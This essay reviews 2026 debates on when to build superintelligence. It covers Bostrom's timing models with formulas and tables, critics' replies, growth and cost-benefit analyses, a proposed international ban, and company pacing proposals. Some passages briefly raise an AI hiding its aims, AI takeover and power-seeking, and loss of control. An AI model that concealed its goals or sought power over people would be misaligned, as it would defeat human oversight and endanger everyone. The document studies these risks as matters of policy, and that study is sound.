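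Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Bostrom replies that everyone will also die if nobody builds it, most of them within a few decades. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

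### Launching now or never

In the first model, people either launch superintelligence immediately or never do. Without it, the average person has 40 more years, roughly the gap between world life expectancy and the median age. If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07 per cent of people that age die each year, and someone who always faced that risk would live for about 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy if

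(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so x can be as high as 97 per cent. If people could expect only 60 years after a successful launch, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The general formula uses the annual death rate, m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and the quality of a year of life, q₀ before and q₁ after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Limit if life is as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
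|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

An average life expectancy can hide a high risk of immediate death. At a risk of 97 per cent, everyone will almost certainly die on the day of the launch, and the average stays above 40 years only because there is a 3 per cent chance of living for 1,400 years. Bostrom told a commenter that he had picked 1,400 somewhat arbitrarily, to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He also said that the model does not show that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable, because it leaves out many things that matter.

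### What waiting buys and what it costs

A real decision would also be about when to launch. In Bostrom's second model, safety research lowers the risk by a constant fraction each year, while people go on dying of other causes. Let p₀ be the risk today and r the continuous rate at which it falls (about 0.105 if research removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year). Someone who waits t years can expect to live

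(1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

years. The first term counts the years they live before the launch. The second is the chance that they are still alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years they can then expect.

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting one year cuts the risk to 45 per cent, a gain of five percentage points. The cost is that 2.5 per cent of people die in the meantime, since m₀ is 1/40, and about half of them would have survived a launch. Waiting is clearly worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and more of the people who die while waiting would have lived. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

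(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

which is about 19 per cent in this example.

That target explains why very slow and very fast research both favour an early launch. If research removes only 1 per cent of the risk each year, the target is 69 per cent, because waiting longer reduces the risk too little to be worthwhile. If it removes 90 per cent a year, the target is about 1 per cent, but the risk falls to that level quickly. The longest waits occur when research proceeds at a rate between these extremes, or when the initial risk is very high.

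| Share of risk removed each year | Risk now 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(For a 95 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the paper prints 14.3 years, but its own formula gives 31.)

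These waits are probably too short, because the model gives everyone, including children, the same 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year. About 0.8 per cent of the world's population dies each year, or 62 million people at 170,000 a day, so the model overstates deaths during a short delay about threefold. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, a 20 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting about 11 years instead of 8 months, and launching at a risk of about 6 per cent instead of 19. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since the death rate among people alive today would rise as they aged, but the wait should still be much longer than 8 months.

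### Impatience and better lives

Many people care less about benefits that come later. Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate, usually 3 per cent a year. At that rate, 1,400 years of expected life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years people have now are worth about 18. A successful launch then makes life less than twice as valuable, rather than 35 times as valuable, so people have less reason to risk a launch. If research could not reduce the risk at all, launching would be worthwhile only if that risk were below 44 per cent.

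The more life would improve after the AI launch, the more people lose by waiting, which favours launching earlier. But this effect has a limit. Once the improvement is large enough, people mainly want the best chance of living to enjoy it, and a still larger improvement does not change which launch date gives them that chance. A large improvement also reverses the effect of discounting, which then favours an earlier launch because impatient people want the better life sooner.

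Extra years may also be worth less to someone who already expects a great many. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. Bostrom models this with a standard measure of risk aversion from studies of how people value health. The table shows the best delay if research removes 10 per cent of the risk each year.

| Assumptions | Risk now 20% | 50% | 80% |
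|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, life as good as now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% rate, life twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| 3% rate, life ten times as good | Launch now | 4.1 years | 8.6 years |
| 3% rate, life twice as good, extra years worth less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In the last case, someone who starts with a 50 per cent risk and waits the best length of time still launches when the risk is 21 per cent. This ordinary kind of risk aversion makes little difference to how much risk is acceptable in the model.

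### Moving quickly, then pausing

Bostrom doubts that safety research makes steady progress. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once they have AGI itself, they can test it, adjust it and use it to help with the research. He therefore expects a burst of progress followed by diminishing returns. In his main scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 or 10 per cent for five more years, and 2 per cent after that.

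At these rates, the first 1.3 years of a pause would remove nearly half the risk. If AGI arrived today with a 20 per cent risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. If progress then slowed to 5 per cent a year, the best pause would still be 1.3 years at a 50 per cent risk, but 6.3 years at 80 per cent. If AGI is five years away and people can bring it forward with no downside, the best plan at a 20 per cent risk is to build it at once and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom summarises this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

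The slogan depends on the burst of progress, and nobody knows whether it would happen. A system that was good at hiding its aims might be no easier to make safe than earlier systems. The pause would also have to come after a company or government has acquired something enormously valuable, while its rivals are catching up. If the people in charge would not stop, developing AGI sooner only leaves less time for research.

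In another version, researchers do not know how dangerous the system is and test it as they go. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Researchers should launch early if it keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. The tests are weak by design, since a system with a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone would pass four times out of five.

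Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, move the work to less careful countries or to the military, or become permanent. Hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance much more suddenly afterwards. He finds it relatively attractive for a leading company to slow down until its competitors catch up, because such a pause ends by itself. But he notes that any company's lead is now only a few months, shorter than most of the best pauses in his models.

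People would also disagree about when to launch superintelligence. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch. Someone might answer that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life, and that society should not risk children's lives to give the old more time. Bostrom replies that life seems complete by old age partly because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. Even now, more than two-thirds of hospital patients over 80 in one study would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health. That is good evidence that old people want to live, but it does not show that they would risk their grandchildren's lives to do so.

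### Has Bostrom changed his mind?

In 2003, Bostrom argued that a total utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to cut existential risk by one percentage point. In the 2026 model, which counts only people alive now, the same reduction justifies a delay of about five months if the risk is already low. The reduction adds 14 years to life expectancy, while a year's delay takes away about 34. Using the actual death rate instead of the model's, the justified delay is about 16 months.

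The two results do not conflict, because the earlier one is based on the interests of everyone who might ever live and the later one only on the interests of people alive now. Bostrom already thought in 2003 that considering only people alive now meant balancing speed against safety.

Bostrom doesn't claim that only existing people matter. He also sets aside what he calls arcane considerations, such as aliens, infinite value and the moral status of digital minds, and says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He had also planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk, but left that for later work that he says might never get done. Without it, people who care about future generations can't use the models to decide when to launch.

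### Critics of the calculation

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) writes in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom is among the people who have most influenced his views on AI, and that Bostrom's paper shocked him. He thinks the paper's caveats let Bostrom promote a reckless policy and then disown it if anyone objects. He argues that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if superintelligence might arrive before the other half of the analysis is published.

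Häggström also objects that the models measure how well people's lives go rather than what people want. He expects the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks it reasonable to ask for the support of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence, though requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban.

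A commenter in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* similarly complained that a planner was deciding about the operation without asking the patient. Bostrom replied that a patient who has the final say can still want somebody to work out the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but a company that launches superintelligence decides for everyone, unlike a patient, who consents only for themselves. So Häggström's demand is a much better objection to acting on the model than to publishing it.

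Another commenter compared the paper's moral stance to that of someone who wants to live and doesn't mind killing others to do so. The commenter added that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a faint hope of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. The comparison seems unfair, since the model counts everyone alive equally. The second objection is stronger, because a generation that gives no weight to its successors will always have a reason to risk their existence for a large enough benefit to itself.

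Bostrom answered that he was working out what one moral view implies, as philosophers often do, and as he had done for the opposite view in earlier papers. He thought governments come closer to benefiting their present citizens than to treating all possible future people equally. The critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether any exist.

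Giving some weight to future people greatly changes the results. One commenter supposed that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the example with a 50 per cent risk that falls by a tenth each year, they could then wait almost 20 years instead of 9.4, which would cut the risk at launch by two-thirds, from 19 per cent to about 6.

Another objection resembles Parfit's two wars. Suppose superintelligence would certainly kill 97 per cent of people and let the other 3 per cent live 1,400 years each. In the first model, this is exactly as good as a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies and a 3 per cent chance that everyone lives 1,400 years. Most people would find the certain killing monstrous. Yet if they care at all about humanity's future, they should think the gamble worse, because the certain killing leaves survivors who could have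 descendants. Bostrom replied that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. These points explain why the certain killing seems worse, but they don't make the gamble attractive.

If the model gives a three-year wait today, it will not give another three years when somebody runs it again next year, because the risk will be lower by then and closer to the target. A commenter had raised this possibility as an objection. Bostrom acknowledges a related danger, that those in charge will always be healthy people who would personally gain by waiting, and that each new group will put off the launch again.

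Commenters also pointed out that superintelligence might do worse than kill people, such as keep them in servitude, and that other research might extend life without the help of superintelligence. Bostrom models the second possibility. If the death rate fell to one in 1,400 when AGI became available, the best pause in one scenario with a 50 per cent risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years, and to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and someone who thought it likely within twenty years would have much less reason to hurry.

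### Growth as a reason to take risks

People might want faster economic growth from AI as well as longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), which Bostrom summarises, the economist Charles Jones considers a planner who can use AI to speed up growth, but only by accepting a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

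Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, with a 1 per cent annual risk of extinction, and people can switch it off at any time and keep what they have gained. Suppose they now value a year of life at four times a year's consumption. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) assumes this ratio for the present. Another year of AI is worth the danger until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, that takes 60 years. By then people consume 400 times as much as they do now, but the cumulative risk of extinction is about 45 per cent. If each doubling adds only half as much wellbeing as the last, they should stop after about eight years, at a cumulative risk of 8 per cent.

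Even people who care only about themselves can be very cautious when the gain is money. Jones finds that they should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces mortality, because then they are risking years of life to gain years of life. In *Life and Growth* (2016), he described safety as a luxury good. As people get richer, they value extra purchases less and staying alive more, so it can be best to slow growth or redirect research towards saving lives.

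Trammell and Aschenbrenner use the same idea to argue that faster technological progress usually makes humanity safer in the long run. In their first model, the risk of catastrophe each year depends only on the level of technology. If humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage, doing so faster lowers the total risk. At 1 per cent a year, the cumulative risk is 39 per cent over fifty years and 22 per cent over twenty-five. Stopping progress at a dangerous level would eventually lead to catastrophe, because the yearly risk would never fall.

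Their second model adds a government that can give up some consumption to reduce the risk. At first people are poor and accept each dangerous technology as it arrives, so the risk rises. As the economy grows, they spend more on safety and the risk falls. Humanity has a chance of lasting survival only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough. In an illustration with 2 per cent growth, a 2 per cent discount rate and a risk of 0.1 per cent a year today, the risk starts to fall in about 25 years. The chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points.

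This is a good answer to the idea that stopping all technology would be safe, but it gives little support for hurrying AI. The result holds only if the jump brings forward vaccines, safety research and wise policy along with dangerous inventions. In an example Trammell and Aschenbrenner give, safety measures keep to a fixed schedule and faster progress reduces the chance of survival to zero. The result also concerns dangers that last as long as a technology exists. If the danger comes from introducing a new technology, as much of the danger from superintelligence may, getting there sooner can leave the total risk unchanged or increase it. Ten years of research that removed a tenth of the remaining risk each year would cut a 20 per cent AI risk to 7 per cent, a gain of 13 percentage points, which is almost twenty times as large as 0.7 percentage points.

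### Whether fear makes people impatient

People may also respond to danger by caring less about the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare the chance m that a particular person dies in a given period with the chance M that humanity goes extinct. A selfish person multiplies the value of anything one period away by (1 − M)(1 − m), because either event would prevent them from enjoying it. In a population of constant size, someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves multiplies it only by 1 − M, because children can take the place of a parent who dies, but nobody is left to benefit after extinction.

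If M rises from zero to 1 per cent a year, that second person should value a benefit fifty years away at about 61 per cent of its former worth. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who accept that extinction is likely will be less willing to invest in preventing it, which makes it even more likely. They suggest that this partly explains why governments spend so little on prevention, and they recommend binding international agreements to offset this effect.

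The first half of the argument is sound, and resembles Thorstad's point that a dangerous future is worth less. The conclusion about prevention is less secure, because nobody in the model can spend anything on reducing M. Someone who expects to die in a fire has less reason to save for retirement but a very good reason to buy a smoke alarm. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge this when they say the paradox disappears if people believe a measure will work. The paradox applies best to slow projects, such as building institutions that would reduce risk only decades from now.

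### What a government would pay

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments don't need longtermism to justify much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the method officials already use for road safety and pollution, is enough. American agencies infer their figure of about $10 million per death prevented partly from how much extra pay workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs. A measure that lowered every American's risk of death by 0.1 percentage points would therefore be worth

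0.001 × $10 million = $10,000

to each person. With about 340 million Americans, that comes to $3.4 trillion, more than a tenth of the country's annual output. The sum leaves out foreigners and everyone not yet born.

Tremlett's objection to extending this figure beyond small safety measures would be right for a large risk, because people without $1 million couldn't pay that much to avoid a 10 per cent chance of death. But most Americans could pay $10,000 over several years to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk, which is not far outside the range that the figure comes from. The total is huge because so many people face the danger at once.

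A programme has to reduce the risk by enough to justify its cost, and the weak point is again the estimate of how much risk the money would remove. Suppose the chance that AI kills everyone is 0.12 per cent, the sceptics' figure from the adversarial collaboration, and that $1 billion of careful spending removes a hundredth of that risk, as Greaves and MacAskill assumed. The reduction is worth about $41 billion to Americans. Many of them would die of other causes before a catastrophe late in the century, but even a quarter of that sum is ten times the cost. If $1 billion removed only a ten-thousandth of the risk, the benefit would be $410 million, less than the programme's cost. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume, citing Shulman and Thornley's estimates, that returns diminish, in which case the first billion dollars should achieve more than the hundredth billion.

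Jones has also asked how much to spend on reducing AI risk, and the same method gives a rough ceiling. Removing a 1 per cent chance of death would be worth $100,000 to each American, more than a year's output per person. Present spending on AI safety is far below that, so the interests of people alive now are enough to justify much more spending if useful projects exist.

The interests of people alive now give weaker support to delaying AI than to spending more on safety. About 3 million Americans die each year, or 0.9 per cent of the population. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a one-year delay would have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about 0.9 percentage points to save as many American lives as it lost. A company that spent an extra $1 billion on safety without slowing down would need to cut the risk by only about one in 3.4 million to justify the expense.

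## What the competing priorities imply for AI policy

People can support more spending on AI safety whether or not they think avoiding extinction should come before everything else. The best-known public appeal on the subject does not depend on that view either. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal ...". Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

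The word "alongside" makes the statement's claim much weaker than Bostrom's. Governments spend money on pandemics and negotiate treaties about nuclear weapons, but they usually put other things first. A signatory might want them to treat AI the same way, and need not care about anyone not yet born, because all three dangers threaten people alive today. Bostrom's argument implies that people should give up almost any other good for a small reduction in existential risk.

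Public opinion fits the weaker claim. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a 2023 poll, as did about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024. But in a survey by Coleman and colleagues, Americans ranked extinction sixth out of eight issues. Anyone who cites the statement to support a drastic policy therefore needs a further argument. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites it in proposing a worldwide halt, although several of the statement's signatories run companies that the halt would stop.

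### Four policies and four priorities

People with different priorities often support the same policy, but usually on different conditions.

| Policy | Preventing extinction | Avoiding bad lock-in | Improving a surviving future | Serving people alive now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow frontier development | For, if researchers use the time well and careless rivals do not take the lead | For, unless the lead passes to someone who would abuse it | For, since work on questions such as the rights of digital minds has barely begun | For, if the delay is short or cuts the risk a lot |
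| Ban superintelligence worldwide | For, if governments can enforce it | Divided, since enforcement requires new powers | For, if the ban can end | For only if the risk is high |
| Concentrate development in one project | For, if it ends a dangerous race | Mostly against | Against, unless many countries and moral views have a say | Unclear |
| Spend more on present harms | Little direct effect | For, where the harm is surveillance or abuse of power | For, where early rules set good precedents | For, where the money helps more than safety work would |

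### How long to wait

About 0.8 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, someone who counts only people alive now should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by at least 0.8 percentage points. A total utilitarian would accept the same delay for a reduction of one in a billion. The two can therefore agree on any slowdown that makes AI much safer, but will disagree about long delays that make it only slightly safer. In Bostrom's timing model, which counts only existing people, waiting is also best in many cases.

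People who worry most about lock-in also have to ask who would get ahead during a slowdown. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. In reply, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. This is a good argument for a short slowdown, but it doesn't show that China would never take the lead during a long one.

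For those who want to make the future better if humanity survives, the value of slowing AI development depends on what people do with the extra time. A slowdown could provide the three years or more that MacAskill would like for work on improving that future, but the handful of people now doing this work would not get far by themselves.

### A draft ban

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president. In their draft, the United States and China lead a coalition that stops anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. Its members would

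- prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴
- forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities
- restrict research that would make general AI systems more capable

People could keep using existing models and developing specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But the limit on training is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

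The restriction on research is the part most likely to offend scientists, and Scher and colleagues dislike it too, but the computing limit would soon fail without it. Better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. After five years at that rate, a permitted run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model as capable as one that needs 243 times as many today. Developers could match today's 10²⁴ run with about 4 × 10²¹ operations, too few for the coalition to monitor.

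Someone who puts preventing extinction first should support the ban if it would work. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and argue that governments impose strict controls on far smaller dangers, such as those of nuclear power. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that restrictions can last, because better algorithms will probably eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They are more hopeful about joint safety research, which could succeed even if other agreements fail.

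If only people alive now count, whether the ban is worthwhile depends heavily on its length. Removing a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies saves 800 million lives in expectation. About 62 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would have prevented nearly all of those deaths, a delay of about 13 years would lose as many lives. A ban of several decades would therefore be too long on this view unless the risk were well above 10 per cent or ordinary medicine made great progress in the meantime.

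The ban could also go wrong by never ending. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of success over many years and an established consensus that their methods work. But the governments in charge might have their own reasons to keep the restrictions. If the restrictions prevented humanity from ever reaching technological maturity, that would be permanent stagnation, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. Maxipok therefore does not automatically favour a ban, and people who support one to prevent extinction should also care about how it ends.

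### Safety bought with concentrated power

Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the power to track chips, monitor training and question researchers, but they argue that the alternative is worse. If a private company builds an aligned superintelligence first, they say, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, with little to stop them from making their rule permanent. This argument is persuasive to anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Someone who expects it in fifty years would be accepting the new government powers now to prevent a distant danger, and might reasonably prefer to rely on ordinary competition law.

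Concentrating development in a single project sharpens the conflict. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers of a race between the United States and China: the rival wins, the race causes a war, or humanity loses control of AI. A single international project, like those the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans proposed for atomic energy in 1946, would remove much of the pressure to neglect safety, but it would also give whoever ran it control of the only superintelligence.

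Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead in AI so that it could slow down at the most dangerous moment. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside America, and that China might go to war to prevent such a monopoly. The plan would also work only if the American government used its lead for safety.

Suppose that merging all frontier development into one project would cut the chance of extinction from 10 to 7 per cent, but raise the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1 to 5 per cent. If extinction is worth 0, a free future 1 and the dictatorship d, the merger changes the expected value of the future from 0.89 + 0.01d to 0.88 + 0.05d, which is an improvement only if d is above 0.25. Someone who cares only about extinction should support the merger whatever the value of d. Someone who follows maxipok should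 oppose it if the dictatorship would count as an existential catastrophe, because the total chance of catastrophe rises from 11 to 12 per cent. People who mainly want longer lives might support it if they expected the dictator to share life-extending medicine.

MacAskill and Assadi's world government raised a similar problem, but AI makes it more urgent because a small group could use obedient systems to seize power. As remedies, Scher and colleagues suggest control by several countries, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them. These safeguards would make a dictatorship less likely, but they might also slow the project's response to a real emergency.

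### The decisions of 2026

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Lifland and colleagues, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, responded by proposing domestic rules, giving existential risk as their reason. Anthropic's chief executive had broader concerns. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) lists loss of control, the use of AI for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption.

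On 30 November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their successors in an accelerating loop), and a controlled pace at the frontier. Anthropic has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of building it, by at least six weeks. Amodei says the company wants to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the model, from theft, and that no incident prompted the delay (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Alignment work guards mainly against losing control, while better security also guards against misuse and against rivals who would steal the model.

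Amodei rejects a full pause on AI development. He thinks it is infeasible and would forgo great benefits for people alive now, and that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first because they could make a bad future permanent. He weighs these concerns against the danger of losing control of AI, and concludes that the right choices can make the risks very small.

The forecasters' estimates suggest that these first steps will make little difference. The AI Futures Project's median estimate of the six-week delay's effect is two to three days, presumably largely because rival companies carry on in the meantime (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested both periods in the AI Futures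 Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a 15 per cent cap on the share of computing that companies use to make AI more capable.

Under the same assumptions as before, the last column shows how much each delay would have to reduce the risk to save as many people alive today as would die because of it.

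| Measure | Estimated delay | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days | 0.005 percentage points |
| 14-day wait before research use | 37 days | 0.08 points |
| 60-day wait before research use | 126 days | 0.27 points |
| 15 per cent cap on computing for capabilities | About a year | 0.8 points |

These are small reductions, so even someone who ignores future generations could easily support the first two measures. The cap might also benefit people sooner by leaving more computing to serve customers. In an illustration by Larsen and Dean, a company cuts the share of its computing used for capabilities from 64 to 19 per cent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 per cent.

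Most of the criticism is that the measures gain too little time. Larsen and Dean expect that the year gained from their cap would probably not prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to negotiate a more durable agreement. Lifland thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary to make the risk very small. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and seek a deal with China. If China refuses, he wants the United States to continue as slowly as it can without losing. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) makes the optimistic assumption that six more generations of models separate the start of recursive self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. Even if a 14-day wait delayed each generation by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days. He compares the proposal to driving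 slightly more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needs to stop.

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman raised a different concern in *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue for keeping humanity in control and preserving individual freedom. They propose evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people, and want companies to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They warn that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

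Altman and Brockman's position goes further than Bostrom's concern with lost potential. They would rather never build superintelligence than give up control to it, even if it would create a wonderful future, which Bostrom's test would allow. On the total view, they would in principle forgo an enormous amount of value.

They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That seems a little harsh, since a threshold would bind if companies agreed on a number. But so far they have no number, and a limit on ability doesn't address who controls the systems below it. Altman and Brockman rely partly on competition to prevent a concentration of power, but competition also makes it hard for any one company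 to slow down.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist David Karpf (2026) objects to letting companies decide the pace of AI development at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial races make the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the current race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown designed by Anthropic could protect its lead. Amodei's call for legislation and outside evaluators partly answers this objection, provided that the companies do not write the rules.

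### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Other critics object to the focus on existential risk itself. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written an influential critique of large language models, replied that the letter ignored harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few hands. An editorial in *Nature* that June likewise urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today.

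The critics worry that frightening predictions distract from these harms. They also object that such predictions describe AI as having a will of its own, when companies decide what to build and whom it affects.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits, and then reported how much various risks worried them. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried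 much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people forget about biased software. They are weaker evidence about priorities, because a person can be very concerned about every risk on a list, while parliaments and regulators have limited time and staff. The experiments measured reactions to a few headlines, and years of such coverage might have a different effect. They also could not show how ministers, editors or donors respond, who decide where most of the money and attention goes.

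Evidence about institutions is patchier. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. That looks like concern about extinction crowding out concern about bias, but the change favoured work on crime and national security at least as much as work on extinction. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers both kinds of danger. It bans practices such as social scoring and places separate duties on the developers of the most powerful general models.

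*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) mentions that the Future of Life Institute received more than $600 million for work on existential risk from AI. Most of it came from one donor's gift of cryptocurrency, and nobody knows whether he would otherwise have given it to work on present harms. To show that concern about extinction crowds out work on present harms, someone would need to find money or staff that moved from one to the other, or a law that failed because legislators were busy with extinction. The claim that companies gain influence by warning about their own products does not depend on such evidence, and Karpf's article makes it look fairly plausible.

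Some work also helps both to prevent extinction and to reduce present harms. Auditors with proper access to a company's AI systems can check whether those systems discriminate against job applicants and whether they deceive users. Funding each problem separately might waste more through duplicated work than either side would gain.

### If the risk is smaller than people claim

How much to spend on reducing extinction risk depends heavily on the size of the risk, and experts seem to disagree about that more than about values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk from AI. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For instance, the AI researchers Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy,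 a pessimist, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. But guests often left their values unstated, and people who thought the topic a distraction may have had little reason to discuss it.

In a paper on the likelihood of an AI takeover, Thorstad argues that the leading arguments do not show that a wide range of AI agents would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. If he is right, he says, poverty, global health, climate change and AI's immediate harms become relatively more attractive causes. He also thinks that governments should have much stronger arguments before they devote so much effort to the danger of a takeover.

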